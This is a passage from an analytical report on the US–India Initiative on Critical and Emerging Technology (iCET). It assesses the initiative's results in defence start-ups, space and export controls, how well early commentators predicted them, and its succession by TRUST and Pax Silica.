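The promise on research was the most vaguely worded of the defence promises. The two countries would cooperate on long-term research "with a focus on identifying" operational uses in maritime security and in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). In other words, they would first work out which tasks their forces wanted new technology for, such as tracking ships or submarines in the Indian Ocean.

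The practical work seems to have moved to the start-up programme. The "Innovation Bridge" of January 2023 became the India–U.S. Defense Acceleration Ecosystem, or INDUS-X, which the two governments launched in June 2023. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and its Indian counterpart, iDEX, set military problems, called "challenges", that companies from both countries compete to solve. In the first round, they awarded up to $1.2 million in seed money to ten companies. They then planned two challenges on surveillance from space, which is close to what the research item had described.

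INDUS-X also has a consortium to help small firms get access to military testing and certification facilities. This access may be worth more to them than the prize money, because start-ups can rarely afford their own test ranges. The organisers held a second summit in February 2024 and planned another for investors in Silicon Valley that September.

According to accounts from 2024, two Indian start-ups, 114ai and 3rdiTech, made the most progress. Both became partners of the US Space Force, working on tracking objects in orbit, combining data from different sensors and making infrared chips. General Atomics, the American drone maker, developed an AI product with 114ai that gives commanders a single picture of land, sea and air. It also agreed to work with 3rdiTech on chips for guided munitions. In September 2024 a related Indian company, Bharat Semi, agreed with the Space Force to build a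 chip plant in India.

These partnerships are a better sign than the seed money, but a military order is a harder test for a defence start-up, and the governments' June 2024 list includes none for the challenge winners. The programme survived the change of administration. In February 2025 Trump and Modi promised another INDUS-X summit that year and announced a sister programme, INDUS Innovation, for start-ups in space, energy and other fields.

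### Space

With their dates, the White House's space promises are easier to check than the others.

| Promise of January 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Advanced training for an Indian astronaut at NASA's Johnson Space Center | Training from 2024; flight to the space station in June 2025 |
| A meeting of American lunar-delivery companies and Indian aerospace firms within a year | Not mentioned in the June 2024 joint fact sheet |
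| A wider exchange of engineers and scientists, and a standing invitation to a NASA management course | Not mentioned in the June 2024 joint fact sheet |
| A commercial space initiative under the two countries' civil space working group | In September 2023 the leaders welcomed efforts to set up a group for it |
| A visit to India by the NASA administrator in 2023 | Bill Nelson went in late November 2023 |
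| Planetary defence on the working group's agenda | In September 2023 the leaders promised American support for India's part in tracking asteroids |

The original promise on astronauts covered only training, but in June 2023 Biden and Modi added a joint mission to the International Space Station, planned for 2024. A year later the two space agencies had a framework for human spaceflight and a carrier for the mission, but were still working to start advanced training.

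Shubhanshu Shukla, an Indian air force pilot, finally launched on 25 June 2025 and spent about eighteen days on the International Space Station. He was the first Indian to go there, and the first in space since Rakesh Sharma flew on a Soviet mission in 1984. The United States provided training and access to the station, but India bought the seat from Axiom Space, an American company, reportedly for more than $60 million.

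The lunar meeting had a more commercial aim. NASA's Commercial Lunar Payload Services programme pays private companies to carry instruments to the Moon, and Indian firms could have supplied them with parts or services. India strengthened its case in August 2023 by landing its own spacecraft near the lunar south pole. The June 2024 fact sheet mostly lists achievements and does not mention the meeting, which weakly suggests that the meeting had not produced much, though NASA may have held it without publicity. By then the two governments were exploring a role for India in Gateway, NASA's planned station in lunar orbit.

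American arms rules also hindered commercial space work. In June 2024 Sullivan and Doval were still promising action "in the coming months" on barriers in the civil and commercial space sector. During Sullivan's last visit to Delhi, in January 2025, his delegation briefed the Indians on changes to American missile-export policy that would make commercial space cooperation easier.

All six space items in the 2023 fact sheet were civilian. By June 2024 the governments had added military ones. India had observed Global Sentinel, an American-led exercise in tracking objects in orbit, and was due to take part in 2025. Officials had also held a table-top exercise on space at the Pentagon in May 2024.

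The largest joint space project of these years, the NISAR radar satellite, predated iCET. NASA and ISRO agreed to build it in 2014, and India launched it on 30 July 2025 to map the Earth's surface twice every twelve days. Lalwani (2026), in *As Rubio Lands in India, the U.S.-India Relationship Is Stronger Than It Looks*, cites NISAR as an example of technical cooperation that kept growing while the two governments quarrelled over tariffs, Russian oil and Pakistan.

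## What did early commentators expect, and how well did they judge?

Commentators in early 2023 foresaw trouble over Russia but not over tariffs. They mostly discussed the simpler question of whether iCET would achieve anything.

### The expectations of early 2023

Tanvi Madan, an India specialist at the Brookings Institution, said iCET "has the potential to be a takeoff point", according to News India Times. She said technology had once divided the US and India but had more recently brought them closer. Atul Keshap, the president of the US–India Business Council, called iCET "a tremendous forum for our two democracies", but his praise is weak evidence because the council exists to promote business between the two countries.

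Rudra Chaudhuri of Carnegie India liked the idea but urged patience, saying that results would take time and that companies and universities would have to work harder.

In an article of 27 February, Chaudhuri tried to clarify what iCET was. Journalists in both countries kept asking him, "What is the deal?" Some wondered whether it was only a new phrase to keep up momentum. Former officials thought it "less significant" than the 2008 nuclear agreement, and one insider asked him, "Is it a real thing?" One headline implied that the American technology was already on offer. Chaudhuri answered that iCET was a framework with at least eight to ten streams of cooperation, each with its own deals to strike, rather than a single deal or the DTTI under a new name.

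Reuters raised the most specific doubts. Its report, carried by VOA, predicted an "uphill battle on each front" and cited American restrictions on military technology, visas for immigrant workers, and India's long dependence on Russian arms.

### Was it a real thing?

Chaudhuri's description has held up fairly well, partly because he said what kinds of deals to look for. In space, he wanted timely licences for Indian start-ups, and some Indian entrepreneurs later got them faster. In chips, he wanted American companies to place a "greenfield bet" on India by building something new there, and Micron announced its plant less than four months later. In quantum technology, he hoped for links between universities, and a few modest ones followed. Space companies did not get the exemptions from American arms rules that he thought they might need.

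The former officials' yardstick also made the nuclear agreement look better than it was. The agreement took an enormous effort and still fell short of its promise. iCET's framework was looser, so it could fail on supercomputers and still make progress on chips. The drawback is that supporters can nearly always point to one stream that is doing well. Chaudhuri wrote that there was "plenty of room for failure", but he didn't say what failure would look like.

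He was less convincing about the DTTI. In February 2023 he wrote that defence was only a part of iCET and "not the central focus". In their October 2024 assessment, Chaudhuri and colleagues recalled that by the January 2023 meeting, defence and export controls were "at the heart of the iCET agenda". The two statements are hard to reconcile. The plans for joint arms production have also run into much the same trouble as the DTTI's did. Those who saw iCET as an upgraded DTTI were therefore partly right, although INDUS-X does differ from the DTTI in relying largely on private companies.

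Madan's "takeoff point" is harder to test because she spoke only of potential. For about eighteen months, events supported her view, as other governments sought similar arrangements. South Korea joined the United States and India in a three-way technology dialogue, which first met in Seoul in March 2024, and Britain and India announced a technology and security initiative that July.

The wider relationship then slumped. Lalwani, writing in October 2026, describes stalled trade talks, record-low Indian public opinion of the United States, and renewed doubts in each capital about the other. He still sees cooperation deepening on defence industry, space, AI infrastructure and maritime security, and suggests that people underrate it because its failures are public while its successes are technical and slow. Madan was about right if she meant technology cooperation, but too hopeful if she meant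 the relationship as a whole, though the pattern she described of alternating friction and cooperation fits the years since 2023 quite well.

### The uphill battles

Reuters was right that technology transfer would be difficult, but probably too pessimistic about its prospects. The United States cleared the jet engine proposal within seven months, though one negotiator told Chaudhuri and colleagues that the effort "broke a lot of eggs" in the American system.

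The sale of 31 American drones to India, an idea dating from at least 2016, was a harder case. While the two governments were working on it in 2023, American officials and members of Congress were dealing with an alleged assassination plot on American soil, purportedly approved by someone in India's security forces. This was the most awkward obstacle to the sale, and nobody had listed it at the launch. The administration and Congress argued over the sale from August 2023 until February 2024. Senator Ben Cardin, chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, then approved it after what he called "months of painstaking discussions". Disagreements over price, technology transfer and production in India caused further delays, and the two governments signed only on 15 October 2024.

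Reuters looked too pessimistic about visas for a while, since the Biden administration made the process somewhat easier. But in October 2026 the Trump administration began a crackdown on Indian technology firms over alleged visa abuse, days before a White House team was due in Delhi to revive technology ties. Lalwani notes that the timing raises questions about how coherent American policy is.

The prediction about Russia was the most accurate of the three. American officials continued to speak of a "Russia problem" when they argued about sharing particular technologies with India. But oil caused more open conflict than arms did. By September 2026 the United States had enacted the Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act. IANS's *India, US discuss energy security, SRIA and civil nuclear cooperation* (2026) reports that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar,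 discussed possible sanctions on countries that trade with Russia and Iran. Jaishankar said he had "reiterated India's interests and concerns". By then the war with Iran had led India to increase its imports of Russian oil again, so Washington was threatening to punish India for purchases that the war had made more necessary.

None of these commentators predicted a tariff dispute. Reuters came closest by noting that India had stayed out of the trade negotiations in Biden's Indo-Pacific Economic Framework. More than a year after Trump raised tariffs on India, negotiators were still working on a trade agreement in Delhi from 30 November to 2 December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US delegation's visit focused on advancing negotiations for bilateral trade agreement* (2026). Trade still grew by almost 12 percent in 2025, to nearly $240 billion, so the tariffs seem to have hurt confidence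 more than trade.

The omission is understandable because commentators were looking at rules that iCET could plausibly change. A national security adviser can press licensing officials to work faster, but he can do much less about a president who wants tariffs.

### Did the leaders stay involved?

The case for iCET depended heavily on attention from the top. The main meetings and changes since the launch show how that attention moved.

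| Date | Event | Who took part or led |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | First iCET meeting, Washington | The two national security advisers |
| December 2023 | Review in Delhi | Their deputies |
| June 2024 | Second full meeting, Delhi | The two national security advisers |
| January 2025 | Closing meeting, Delhi | The two national security advisers |
| February 2025 | TRUST replaces iCET | Trump and Modi |
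| February 2026 | India joins Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group | Officials including a State Department under secretary |
| September 2026 | Talks on TRUST and Pax Silica, New York | India's foreign secretary and two State Department under secretaries |
| October 2026 | Planned visit to Delhi to revive TRUST | White House staff |

The second full meeting missed the White House's target by more than five months. The argument over the alleged plot overlapped with the delay and may partly explain it. Even so, the advisers or their deputies met at least once each calendar year, not far from the schedule Carnegie India had recommended. A senior official told Chaudhuri and colleagues that "the mood was great" at the June 2024 talks.

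They were less sure that it would last. iCET was designed with few permanent institutions of its own so that officials could act quickly and deal with problems in unconventional ways. They warned that this made it "personality driven" and put it at risk when the officials leading it moved on. The warning proved right about the American side, as Sullivan left office three months later. Doval stayed, and in August 2026 he was still discussing "strategic cooperation" with the American ambassador, according to IANS's *US envoy Gor, NSA Doval discuss deepening strategic cooperation* (2026).

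Trump and Modi kept many of iCET's subjects in its successor, TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilising Strategic Technology). The new initiative has survived, but it no longer seems to get the same attention. When India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, met the American under secretary for political affairs in September 2026, the Indian ministry listed TRUST as one of five subjects, along with energy, sanctions, nuclear power and an Indian Ocean initiative.

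Misri separately discussed critical technologies with Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, and they agreed to work together through Pax Silica, a group that has taken over some of iCET's goals for chips. It covers mineral processing, chip manufacturing, computing, logistics, energy and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *US Under Secretary Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica* (2026). At the signing ceremony in February, Helberg called the group's declaration "a roadmap for a shared future".

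India's place in the group is not entirely settled. IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026) reported that four months after the signing, the Trump administration described India as a potential "comprehensive partner". In early December, Helberg was preparing to visit India to take the work further. Pax Silica is also a different kind of arrangement from iCET, since India is one partner in an American project, whereas under iCET it negotiated alone with Washington, with its own security adviser chairing.

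For the October visit, Hindustan Times expected the White House team to arrive before Rubio. Neither government seems to have announced a result or confirmed that the team travelled. Rubio met Jaishankar in Mumbai on 20 October, while the two countries were still trying to finalise their trade deal, according to ABC News' *Rubio and Jaishankar hold talks in Mumbai* (2026). That meeting would have been a convenient occasion to announce a technology agreement, so the team probably achieved little publicly, if it went at all.

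### Carnegie India's verdict

In October 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that iCET was delivering results. They wrote the most detailed assessment of the initiative and are unusually open about their method.

They drew on official texts, interviews and notes from closed meetings, and compared what the governments had promised with what had visibly happened. Where there was no clear outcome, they judged "momentum", which they acknowledge readers cannot check. They granted that officials have political reasons to "pad" joint statements, but found nothing false in them.

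Their main standard was the joint statement of June 2023, supplemented by the fact sheets. This was lenient, because the statement came nearly five months after the launch and Biden and Modi used it to welcome things that had just happened, such as Micron's investment and the engine memorandum. Testing what followed from the January 2023 promises would mean giving less credit for these and more weight to items such as AI standards.

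The "yes" is based mainly on chips, space, export controls and a few defence projects. The authors did not assess quantum computing, Open RAN, critical minerals or clean energy, and they assessed defence only briefly because colleagues had already written about it. On AI, they had "not seen much happen" beyond semi-official meetings of officials, companies and experts. On biotechnology, they thought much remained to be done. They saw no sign that the engine agreement was off track, but more than two years later GE and HAL had still not announced a contract.

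Chaudhuri and colleagues call their part in the process "participant observation", a term from anthropology for studying a group from within. Taking part gave them access an outsider would not have had, but also a stake in the result. Many of their best quotations come from unnamed officials.

The paper makes one error that favours iCET. It says the January 2023 fact sheet mentioned cooperation on regulation only in connection with telecoms, but the fact sheet also included the standing mechanism and the promise on supercomputer exports. Leaving these out makes the starting point look lower and the later progress on export controls look greater.

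But they also report that people around the initiative talked of "iCET fatigue", because the governments had announced more than they could carry out. Congressional staff were asking what more India could do. Some Americans wanted to know whether India could help the United States beat China in technology, while India mainly wanted manufacturing and economic development, so a project that one country considered a success could disappoint the other.

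### Who deserves the credit?

Even where something clearly happened, it is hard to show that iCET caused it. Chaudhuri and colleagues ask of Micron, "Whose win is it?", and say the question is almost impossible to answer with evidence. They say much the same about the jet engine, which might be an achievement of iCET or an older plan presented as new. Officials told them in 2022 that iCET was partly meant to revive stalled projects. That is a reasonable purpose, but it means iCET could claim credit for both new projects and old ones.

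The evidence for a causal effect varies a good deal from case to case:

- **The Artemis Accords.** India signed these American-led principles for space exploration in June 2023. A senior official said India would not have done so without iCET. This is the most direct claim of cause and effect, but it comes from one unnamed official, and talks had been under way since 2022.
- **The drones.** The authors think that direct links between the two security councils rescued the sale. This is plausible, because the sale had been pending for years and then survived a serious dispute. But both governments wanted it anyway.
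- **The Entity List.** This American list names organisations that face extra export restrictions. It included about 300 Indian companies in the late 1990s and fewer than ten by 2024. Here most of the credit belongs to earlier governments, as the authors accept.

Chaudhuri and colleagues declined to guess what would have happened without iCET. Later events offer a rough test, because the American adviser who helped lead it has left and political relations have worsened. GE and HAL still settled their technical terms in 2026, and the two countries kept working on chips and space. This suggests that such projects no longer needed the two advisers to push them. It does not show that the projects could have started without that push, and the DTTI's record suggests that some would have struggled.

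Some early commentators also raised the possibility that iCET might lose its purpose if either country's relations with China improved. By October 2026, both relationships had warmed somewhat. Lalwani describes India's renewed engagement with Beijing and an American "courtship" of China that revived Indian fears of a world run by two powers. US–India technology cooperation continued, but neither government had stopped hedging against China, since Pax Silica is partly an effort to reduce dependence on vulnerable supply chains.
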